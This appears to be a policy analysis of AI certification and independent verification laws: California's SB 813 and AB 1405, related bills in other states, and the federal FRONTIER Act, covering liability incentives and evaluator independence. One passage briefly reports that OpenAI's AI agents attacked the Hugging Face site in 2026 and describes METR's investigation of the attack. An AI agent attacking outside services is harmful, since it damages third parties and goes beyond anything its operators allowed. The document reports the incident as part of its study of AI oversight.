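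The example also assumes that the developer can pay. A start-up with $100 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however much harm it causes. Even if claimants won 60% of cases, the precaution would reduce the start-up's expected liability by only $300,000, so the start-up would not spend $2 million on it. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with enough money would want the precaution taken. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs of their actions unless they are liable for them. An insurer has no reason to charge a developer more for a danger that neither of them will have to pay for.

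Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, wrote in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that some AI companies expect their products to transform the world and may see a long lawsuit as a minor nuisance. If he is right, liability deters developers less than the table suggests, and so does the threat of losing a certificate whose main benefit is protection from liability. He concluded that only a government able to intervene before a release can deal with the worst risks. An MRO could refuse to certify a dangerous model, but it could not stop the developer from releasing it uncertified.

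Reputation also gives an immune developer some reason to be careful, since customers may leave a company whose model causes a disaster. This incentive is probably weaker for harms to strangers than for harms to its customers.

### When certification can replace liability

Supporters of the bill had a good reply to the committee, which was that an MRO could require the precaution as a condition of certification, and the developer would then take it to obtain the immunity. In the podcast interview, Hadfield described lawsuits and certification as alternative ways of making companies take reasonable care. In a lawsuit, the court decides only after somebody has been hurt what the company should have done, whereas certification would settle the question beforehand. Lawsuits are also very expensive, and many people cannot afford to bring one. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's cofounder, added that the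 goal should be to have fewer people injured rather than to give injured people better remedies.

Whether the reply works depends partly on how strong liability was to begin with. If a developer has a 30% chance of losing in court, then without a certificate it skips the precaution and expects to pay $3 million in damages. With a certificate that requires the precaution and grants complete immunity, it spends $2 million on the precaution and pays no damages. It gains by joining as long as certification costs less than $1 million, and the model becomes safer. Injured people lose the right to sue but are better off on average, because their expected uncompensated loss falls from $7 million ($10 million of harm minus $3 million in damages) to $5 million.

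The result is different for a developer that faces a 60% chance of losing. It would have bought the $2 million precaution even without immunity, and would have expected to pay another $3 million in damages. Immunity saves it the $3 million but makes the model no safer. Injured people bear all $5 million of the expected harm instead of $2 million.

With these numbers, exchanging immunity for the precaution makes the model safer only if the claimants' chance of winning is between 20% and 40%. Above 40%, the developer would take the precaution anyway. Below 20%, it expects to pay less than $2 million in damages, so it has no reason to join. The exact range depends on the invented figures, but with any figures, liability must be strong enough to make developers join and too weak to make them take the precaution otherwise.

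Leicht pointed out that the offer of legal protection is attractive because developers fear unpredictable lawsuits, so the scheme's supporters have a reason not to make liability law clearer and fairer. Freedman admitted that nobody yet knows how courts will divide responsibility for AI between its developers and users. He thought the threat of lawsuits had not yet had much practical effect on AI companies. If so, certification could plausibly add some safety, but many developers may see little need for a certificate.

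The reply also depends on the certifier knowing about the precaution, requiring it, and checking that the developer has taken it. If a rival MRO did not require the extra testing, the developer could save $2 million by switching. The Attorney General could prevent this by making the precaution a minimum requirement for every plan, but the March version gave the Attorney General no explicit power to do so.

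New information is harder to deal with. Researchers might discover a cheap way to prevent a serious misuse of a model six months after an MRO certified it. A developer that could still be sued would have a reason to adopt the fix that week, while one with immunity could wait until its MRO asked. An MRO that revised its requirements quickly and enforced them between audits would solve much of this problem, and the plans had to include some provision for updates and later failures to comply. But how quickly the system responded would then depend on the MRO, while under ordinary liability anyone who might have to pay has a reason to look for dangers.

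Certification therefore works best as a replacement for liability when experts already know which precautions matter and an outsider can easily check them. The security of a developer's computers might meet those conditions, but the dangerous abilities of a new frontier model probably do not, because even good testers can miss them. The case for keeping both certification and the right to sue is stronger for such dangers.

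### From an affirmative defence to a rebuttable presumption

McNerney agreed to amend the bill at the April hearing, and the committee approved it 10–0. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, among the ten who voted for it. The amended text appeared on 1 May.

It replaced the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model or application had taken due care. The fleet company in the staff's example would no longer benefit, since the presumption protected only developers. Certificates would now apply to particular models and applications instead of companies. The Attorney General would also have to write regulations setting minimum requirements for plans and addressing conflicts of interest, including rules on reporting an MRO's board members, donors and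 income from certification. The ban on modifying plans remained, but these regulations would have made it less important.

The two versions of the bill compare with Ball's plan like this:

| | Ball's plan, April 2025 | SB 813, 26 March 2025 | SB 813, 1 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the private bodies | A commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Who gets protection | Certified developers | Anyone sued over a certified system | Developers of certified systems |
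| Which claims | Tort claims over misuse by others | Injury and property damage | Injury and property damage |
| Strength of protection | Complete | Complete | The court presumes due care |
| What defeats it | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | Contrary evidence that the court accepts |

The presumption was easy to overcome because the amended text did not require especially strong evidence. A claimant could rebut it "by the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption".

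Suppose a certified chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice. Her lawyer calls an expert, who testifies that a careful developer would have tested the chatbot on questions like hers and that this developer did not. If the court finds that the testimony contradicts the presumption, the presumption no longer applies, and the jury decides whether the developer was careless. The patient would have needed such an expert even without the presumption.

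The presumption might therefore have made little difference in a large case, but it would have mattered more in a small one. Someone who has lost $20,000 may not be able to afford an expert on AI, and without evidence to rebut the presumption she would lose. The reports on risks and incidents that developers would make to their MRO might contain such evidence, but the March text did not address whether an injured person could obtain them. If she could, what a developer told its MRO might be used to defeat the presumption, which would revive Ball's worry that liability discourages disclosure.

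Freedman called the new version a fairly light touch. He said the certificate would provide a good amount of proof that a developer had not been negligent, but a claimant could counter it with proof of negligence. He was open to making the protection stronger or weaker. Fathom mainly wanted an incentive large enough to bring companies into the scheme.

The amended bill probably no longer offered one. If the presumption cuts the developer's chance of losing in the earlier example from 60% to 50%, the precaution saves $2.5 million, which is still more than its $2 million cost, so the committee's worry about incentives mostly disappears. But a developer that takes the precaution expects to pay $4.5 million in total with a certificate and $5 million without one. Complete immunity would have reduced its expected liability by $3 million, while the presumption reduces it by at most $500,000, and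 an annual audit of a frontier model could easily cost more than $500,000. Ball had predicted that some companies would probably decline to take part if they received only a presumption.

The scheme might still have worked with a weaker reward. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that developers might seek certificates to win the trust of customers and government buyers. Building owners, for example, pay for LEED certification even though it brings no legal protection. But a bank choosing an AI system may care more about its reliability than about whether it could help someone make biological weapons, so customer demand might do little to reduce the dangers that most worried the bill's supporters.

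The amended bill went to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills will cost the state. Its analysis identified potentially significant costs for the Attorney General's department, which could charge MROs fees to recover them. It also suggested that the presumption might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complex, with each day in court costing about $10,500. It is unclear why a rule that favours defendants would attract more claims, but extra complexity is plausible because the two sides could argue over whether a certificate covered the exact version of a model that caused an injury.

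According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs, on 12 May and blocked it on 23 May. McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, replacing MROs with independent verification organisations. The version that became law that September treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

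## State laws on independent AI verification in 2026

When McNerney revived SB 813 in January 2026, the bill no longer protected developers from lawsuits. The amendment of 5 January deleted the presumption of reasonable care, according to the legislature's digests of each version, collected on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. Over the next eight months, legislators moved the job of writing standards from private certifiers to a new state commission and then dropped the commission.

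### Why the presumption disappeared

McNerney does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly, but the bill's history suggests two possible reasons. One is cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned in 2025 that the presumption might burden the courts, then blocked the bill. It passed the new version 5–2 on 22 January 2026. However, the Senate staff's January analysis still repeated the old estimate, which included court costs from the deleted presumption, so the deletion may not have influenced the committee much.

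Opposition from consumer groups and lawyers for injured people better explains why the legal protection was deleted. The Consumer Attorneys of California had objected only to that protection. They were still listed as opponents in late January, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several other advocacy groups. By the Assembly hearing on 1 July, the privacy committee's staff listed only business associations as opponents. The bill had also changed in other ways by then, so the deletion may not be the only reason the advocacy groups were no longer listed.

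Deleting the presumption also removed the main reason for a developer to pay for certification. TechNet, which had never liked the bill, then complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

### From private certifiers to a state commission

The January version renamed the private certifiers "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) and moved their oversight from the Attorney General to a new state commission. The certifiers' work otherwise changed little.

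The bill text quoted in Cen (2026), *CA bills on AI auditing*, required each applicant's plan to propose a definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure it and a target level. The commission would decide whether the plan was good enough. In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, by contrast, the government sets the acceptable level of risk, and every private regulator must meet it. Under the bill, the commission could have approved, for example, one IVO's plan that accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model would help cause a major cyberattack, and another's that accepted 1 in 1,000. Developers could then have chosen the laxer IVO.

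The Senate staff also wrote that an IVO could "adopt regulations as necessary". That would have been an unusual power for a private body, given how courts have treated private rulemaking. The legislature's digest gave the power to the commission instead, which is more plausible because the regulations were for administering the scheme.

The Senate passed this version 31–7, but McNerney replaced most of it in June. The new text created a seven-member commission with representatives of a large AI business, a small one, academic safety researchers, civil society and workers, plus the Attorney General and the head of the state accountancy board. The commission would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would be used to test whether an AI system met California law, and an "advanced safety standard" to identify systems that went well beyond it. Ordinary auditors could check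 systems against the minimum standards, while IVOs would specialise in the advanced ones. Outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to consider.

In six months, the private bodies had gone from writing standards to applying those set by a public commission. Some supporters liked this version because the commission could update its standards without a new statute. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into law might be obsolete before they took effect.

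The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and cybersecurity to judge the tests for all of them. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The point about expertise is fair, and the committee's staff suggested working groups to address it. But taking many years is a serious drawback for AI, as the delays to the European standards showed. The chamber also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review.

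On 1 July, the Assembly committee gave legislative leaders two of the commission's appointments and added the clause that makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. It also required the commission to review its standards "regularly" instead of at least once a year, so that reviews would not take up all its time as the standards multiplied. The staff described these changes as a response to feedback from interested groups but did not say who had asked for the evidence clause.

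Later that summer, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standard. They gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, rather than to the standing expert body some advocates had wanted. The Senate accepted the final text 37–0 on 30 August, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What the signed law requires

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they lose their status. That deadline falls nearly 16 months after Newsom signed the law. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about twentyfold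 between the signing and the deadline.

Under the text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical skill, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. For example, it could charge $500,000 whatever it found, but not $400,000 plus a $100,000 bonus for a favourable report.

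This rule removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but an IVO can still lose a developer's business the following year if the developer dislikes its honest report. The same incentive was behind the false pollution reports in Gujarat, where the inspected plants chose their own auditors.

The agency must consider several grounds for suspending an IVO or ending its status:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
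- important false statements in its application, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- poor record-keeping;
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The grounds for revocation no longer include obsolete methods, as they did in both the 2025 bill and the January version. The agency could still argue that outdated tests are a sign of incompetence. The law also drops the three-year limit on an IVO's status, so unless the agency adds a limit, an IVO would not have to show periodically that its methods still work.

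Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. It has to summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its application, or to its governance and funding, that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

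The report doesn't have to include the IVO's findings. Under the January version, IVOs would have published their combined results, the capabilities and risks they had observed, and whether developers had fixed the problems the IVOs identified. Legislators reading the new reports will learn how an IVO works and whether its funding has changed, but they may not learn whether AI is becoming more dangerous. They will also have little to compare when judging which IVOs are lenient.

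### What an audit is worth in court

Nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, sell or use AI in California. Failing to follow a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. The only legal incentive is the evidence clause, which makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with an identified standard relevant but not decisive in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

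The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result. If an auditor warned a developer that its chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines, and the developer released it anyway, a patient's lawyer would be at least as keen to show the jury the audit as the developer would be to hide it. Developers therefore have some reason to avoid audits that might go badly, which is a milder form of the problem Ball identified in ordinary liability.

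The clause also covers audits by non-IVOs that followed an identified standard. Official status therefore gives an IVO's work no automatic advantage in court over a competitor's, although a jury may find the IVO's work more impressive. Official status mainly helps an IVO's reputation, and it may matter more if a future law requires developers to use an IVO.

California juries could probably have heard about such audits without the clause, since courts already admit evidence of industry standards. The clause makes it harder for a claimant to argue that an audit is irrelevant, and harder for a developer to argue that it settles the case. This gives developers only a small incentive to spend several hundred thousand dollars on an audit. Their customers, their insurers and the laws of other states will probably influence the decision more.

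### Which standards remain private

The state agency decides who qualifies as an IVO, but the signed law does not tell it to write safety tests for AI. When it sets its criteria, the agency must identify and consider existing standards and good practice from public bodies, standards organisations, auditors, AI companies and independent experts. An applicant must name the benchmarks, measurements and methods it proposes to use. Most of the technical work therefore stays outside government, and the agency chooses among the results.

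This gives private experts less power than in 2025, when a certifier's own standard could have defeated a lawsuit. It also gives them less direction than Hadfield and Clark wanted, because no public body has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The agency could approve two IVOs that use very different tests, as long as both were competent and independent.

The agency must convene working groups to help it identify standards and write its criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it harder for one developer to promote a test that only its own model passes, though rivals can still share an interest in cheap, easy tests. American consensus committees customarily limit the industry's share of the seats, but the law sets no such limit and doesn't specify how the groups reach decisions. The agency must report the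 groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders should be able to see at least some of what they recommended.

The drafting is inconsistent about what an IVO does. It defines an IVO as an "AI auditor", meaning someone who carries out a "covered" audit, which examines whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. But another clause says an organisation need not audit compliance with state law to register as an IVO. The agency will have to decide whether IVOs are mainly compliance auditors or specialists in dangerous capabilities. The two jobs need different people. Someone trained in auditing can check that a developer followed its written procedure for testing a model, but judging whether the tests would detect help with a cyberattack requires expertise in cyberattacks.

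It is also unclear how the agency "identifies" a standard for the evidence clause. If it only has to publish a list, it could add a better test within weeks, faster than a legislature could. It could also leave an old test on the list for years, because "regularly" sets no deadline.

### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under the version before legislators in April 2026, which Cen quotes, an auditor would have to enrol before carrying out any AI audit required by state law. The auditor would pay a fee, describe its methods to the state, and provide evidence for any claims about their accuracy.

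The April text had stricter rules than SB 813 on employment between auditors and the companies they audited. An auditor could not audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months, or take a job there for 12 months afterwards. It could have no financial interest in the company beyond its fee. It also had to keep its records for ten years and could not retaliate against employees who reported violations to the authorities. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version also gave members of the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

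Enrolling as an auditor is easier than being designated an IVO. An enrolled auditor must supply information and follow the rules, while an IVO must persuade the agency that it has expertise in AI risk.

The register is odd because California had few audits for it to cover. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that, as of July 2026, no bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in the state. Legislators had removed such requirements from the 2025 law on frontier AI, a law on companion chatbots and a bill on bias in health care. The governor vetoed another bill, on chatbots for children, that had included audits in an earlier version.

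Business groups had helped create this situation. In a letter opposing AB 1405, they called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and argued that audits needed professional standards, a duty of confidentiality and penalties for misconduct. The two laws are a reasonable response to that argument. California is trying to establish which auditors are competent first, so that a later law can require developers to use them. But few organisations may invest in becoming auditors until the law requires audits.

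### Virginia, Connecticut, Ohio and Illinois

Legislators in four other states took up independent verification in quite different ways:

| Measure | Stage reached | Who has to act | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | State agency; developers may volunteer | Designates IVOs and identifies standards |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors | Keeps a public register |
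| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed April 2026 | A legislative commission | Studies whether to license IVOs |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed both chambers, May 2026 | State agency; companies may volunteer | Sets safety goals and approves up to five IVOs |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | Organisations seeking a licence | Would license IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed both chambers, May 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Requires an independent audit every year |

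Virginia has only ordered a study. The governor approved the House version on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to examine the size of the risks, existing standards and methods, other states' experience, the cost, and whether there are identifiable and measurable ways to determine levels of risk. The last question is the most important because the whole model depends on the answer. If the commission favours independent verification organisations (IVOs), it must also consider whether a state agency could license them. The list does not mention protection from lawsuits, the most disputed part of California's first bill. The report was due on 1 November 2026.

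Connecticut's pilot comes closer to a regulatory market. Fathom, which campaigned for it, says the state would set safety goals and private independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work out how to test whether AI models meet them. The Department of Consumer Protection would approve up to five IVOs, and companies could volunteer their models for verification. An institute at the University of Connecticut would evaluate the pilot and advise on whether to make it permanent.

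A verified company would also gain what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. This could mean either that a jury is allowed to hear about the verification, as in California, or that the court presumes the company took reasonable care. The difference is large for an injured person who cannot afford an expert.

Ohio's bill, *H. B. No. 628*, would create a licence for independent verification organisations that verify how companies reduce AI risks. TechNet cited the Ohio and Connecticut measures as evidence of a growing "patchwork", in which developers could face conflicting ideas of good practice. That complaint is stronger against compulsory rules than voluntary ones. Connecticut's evaluators would consider whether states should recognise one another's verifications, and California's law directs its agency to accept similar audits where practicable.

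Illinois went furthest. SB 315 resembles California's 2025 frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, but also requires an annual audit by an outside organisation with access to everything it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe important departures, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. Two state authorities can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

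*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, stated in November that the law had inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the Illinois bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. In California, by contrast, the trade associations fought a voluntary scheme. Large developers may prefer a clear duty that also binds their competitors over a voluntary one whose legal consequences are hard to predict.

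The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer has done what the law and the developer's own plan require. If the plan promises only a weak test of whether each model can help with biological weapons, an auditor could find that the developer ran the test as described and complied in full, even though the test would miss a serious danger. The auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's procedures, but the law largely leaves the content of the plan to the developer.

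Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but are much less developed for AI. It requires audits but does not set up a system to decide who is qualified to perform them. California, which does not require audits, is setting up such a system, and its designations could help developers in Illinois who want an auditor whose competence a state has already checked. A federal law could override either state's law.

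### Access to the models

Qualified verifiers are scarce, and existing ones depend on the companies they assess. An outsider can test only the public version of a model unless the developer agrees to provide more. In the Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators felt they had to be careful what they said if they hoped to get access again. She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports.

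Her remark is second-hand, and she did not name the evaluators, but the incentive she describes is obvious. SB 813's payment rule doesn't address it, because an IVO that charged a fixed fee and took no bonuses could still soften a report to keep its access. Illinois partly addresses the problem by giving auditors a legal right to the materials they need, though the developer still chooses the auditor.

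A proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 describes evaluators' access in more detail. An evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions, and could criticise the developer's conduct during the review. It would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential. The right to publish criticism is particularly valuable because a developer could not easily hide a bad result. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, but these terms would expose it to more scrutiny than California's law does.

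Outsiders have sometimes found faults in AI systems without any contract with the developer. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. Members of the public could check this by comparing photographs, but few could safely test whether a model helps design a weapon, and none could test a model that a developer uses only internally. Public scrutiny can therefore supplement formal audits but cannot replace them for the most serious risks.

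### Money for independent tests

Testing a frontier model thoroughly can be very expensive. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running its models. METR did the work with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

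An investigator that cannot afford to work without free credits from the company under investigation is in a weak position if the company offers less next time. The credits are not a fee, though, and accepting them does not show that METR softened its findings. If METR had paid the bill itself, it would have given the company $400,000. Using a related model raises a separate concern, because that model might fail to flag behaviour that it shares with the model under investigation, or might rate that behaviour as acceptable.

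SB 813 does not make clear whether an IVO could accept such help. The bill calls for an IVO to have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading could rule out almost any serious test of a private model, since only the developer can supply access and often the computing power. The agency will probably have to allow credits while requiring IVOs to disclose them and developers to promise them before anyone knows the result.

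A common fund would help more. If five developers each paid $800,000 a year into a fund controlled by an independent body, it could pay for ten investigations as expensive as METR's, and no investigator would have to ask a developer for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on outside assessors that they select. Anthropic's proposal also suggests public or pooled funding. Neither of California's two laws creates a fund, although a fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy.

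### Conflicts of interest among evaluators

California's agency will look to existing standards when it defines independence. One candidate is AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent assessments. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current work.

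He illustrates what the gaps in the wording might permit with a hypothetical evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a much better job during the assessment. Although the example is not evidence that any evaluator has behaved this way, rules on conflicts of interest exist to prevent temptation as well as to punish proven misconduct. The field is small, so many qualified people will have worked for a developer or hope to.

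The 12-month limits in the April version of AB 1405 would address some of these cases. The sister's job offer would be worth less if the evaluator had to wait a year to accept it. The limits would not cover an evaluator's donors or stop a developer from inviting back only friendly evaluators. A ban on all past ties could leave the state with almost nobody to designate, so it may have to rely partly on disclosure until the field grows.

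Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful AI, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Their recommendations were due in November 2026. An embedded evaluator would see problems earlier and would not have to negotiate access for each test. But embedded evaluators might also fail to report problems, as happened with the 737 MAX, when engineers who worked inside Boeing and answered to its managers did not pass on what they knew.

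### Conditions for a useful assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more harm than good. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that assessors must examine the most important ways an AI system can cause harm and the harms that most affect people. It also warns against an assessment system that protects AI companies more than the public.

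Its cautionary example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If a law covers only software that largely replaces a human decision, an employer can have a manager glance at each recommendation and conclude that the software needs no audit. California's definition of a covered audit creates a similar risk, because a company could have all the internal controls that state law requires and still have a dangerous model.

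The centre's companion paper, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, explains why better legal drafting would not be enough. Researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. They cannot easily predict how people will use or misuse a general-purpose system, and they disagree about which risks matter most. A hiring tool has one main use, so an auditor can compare its results for men and women. A general-purpose model might write a poem, diagnose an illness or search a company's network for weaknesses, and a good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform on the others.

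This argument supports narrow verification claims. An IVO that reported "this version resisted these attacks in March" would give a customer or jury a specific finding to weigh, whereas a general seal of safety would encourage people to rely on tests that the IVO never ran. Miranda Bogen, the centre's chief technologist, told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called California's laws a first step towards a system that requires more audits.

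Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, remains the main advocate of the IVO model. It argues that governments lack the technical skill to oversee AI directly, and that IVOs can update their methods as the technology changes while the state sets the goals. It also argues that a voluntary seal would reward careful companies and give customers confidence. Fathom compares the model with financial auditing and product certification, but their record is more mixed than the comparison suggests.

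Fathom also says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. This addresses one suspicion about its motives, but it is still unclear how IVOs would stay independent when their income would come largely from the companies they verify.

The Connecticut pilot would test Fathom's argument better than SB 813 can, because the state would set the safety goals and an outside institute would study the results. The study will be difficult because careful companies are more likely to volunteer, so verified models might cause fewer problems than others even if verification achieved nothing. The evaluators could learn more by having two IVOs assess the same model without seeing each other's work. If one regularly found dangers that the other missed, Connecticut would know that approving an IVO did not guarantee thorough testing.

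## Federal bills and the White House accord in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is the most detailed American plan for compulsory independent verification. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The version introduced in July 2026 would also override state laws such as the Illinois audit requirement. This federal preemption became the most disputed part of the bill.

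### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preempting state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

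Under the draft, large frontier developers would have hired a licensed IVO to report every six months on whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. In return, for three years, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this was much narrower than the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected 99–1 in July 2025.

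Groups representing industry, civil society and labour quickly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* quotes the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI as saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

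Bullock, who studies AI law, liked the draft's auditing system but thought the preemption clause would do more harm than the rest would do good. Courts interpreting similar clauses have often looked at what a state law does in practice. If a state told chatbot companies how to treat children, for example, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court could decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock expected the draft to displace the Texas and Colorado laws and the state laws on frontier models. He also noted that the draft penalized a developer for failing to hire an auditor but might not have required it to act on the auditor's findings.

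Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it went to two House committees that day. The sponsors kept the draft's core rules for frontier models but left out its whistleblower protection and its sections on matters such as schools and layoffs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes several changes, including a new public register of large developers and a shorter deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, cut from 15 days to 72 hours.

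### What the largest developers would have to do

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), puts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new frontier model. A company with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years must also write and follow a public plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an outside auditor checks every year whether it has done so. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must hire an IVO.

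The IVO judges whether the plan and the developer's conduct generally are good enough, a question the Illinois audit mostly leaves to the developer. The assessment also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems.

At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

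An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding of danger. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

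The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks before the bill was introduced, the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thought the government had been caught by surprise and had relied on powers not designed for AI.

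The IVO itself cannot fine a developer or shut down a model, which should make the scheme easier to defend under the court rulings on private enforcement.

### Who writes the assessment rules

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law, after public comment. Each organisation that wants a licence would then propose its own tests, measurements and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every element of its plan adequate.

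The developer also writes some of the rules, because its own plan sets the risk thresholds it uses when deciding whether to release a model. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for these plans too and must review those requirements every year, but the bill sets no timetable for reviewing the requirements for assessments.

Independent experts have a smaller role. The Under Secretary must create procedures for forming expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. Each panel covers one or more specific dangers, so one might advise on biological weapons and another on cyberattacks. The panels do not write standards and cannot veto a licence, and the bill does not specify who sits on them. No committee of companies, civil society groups and academics votes on the text of any rule.

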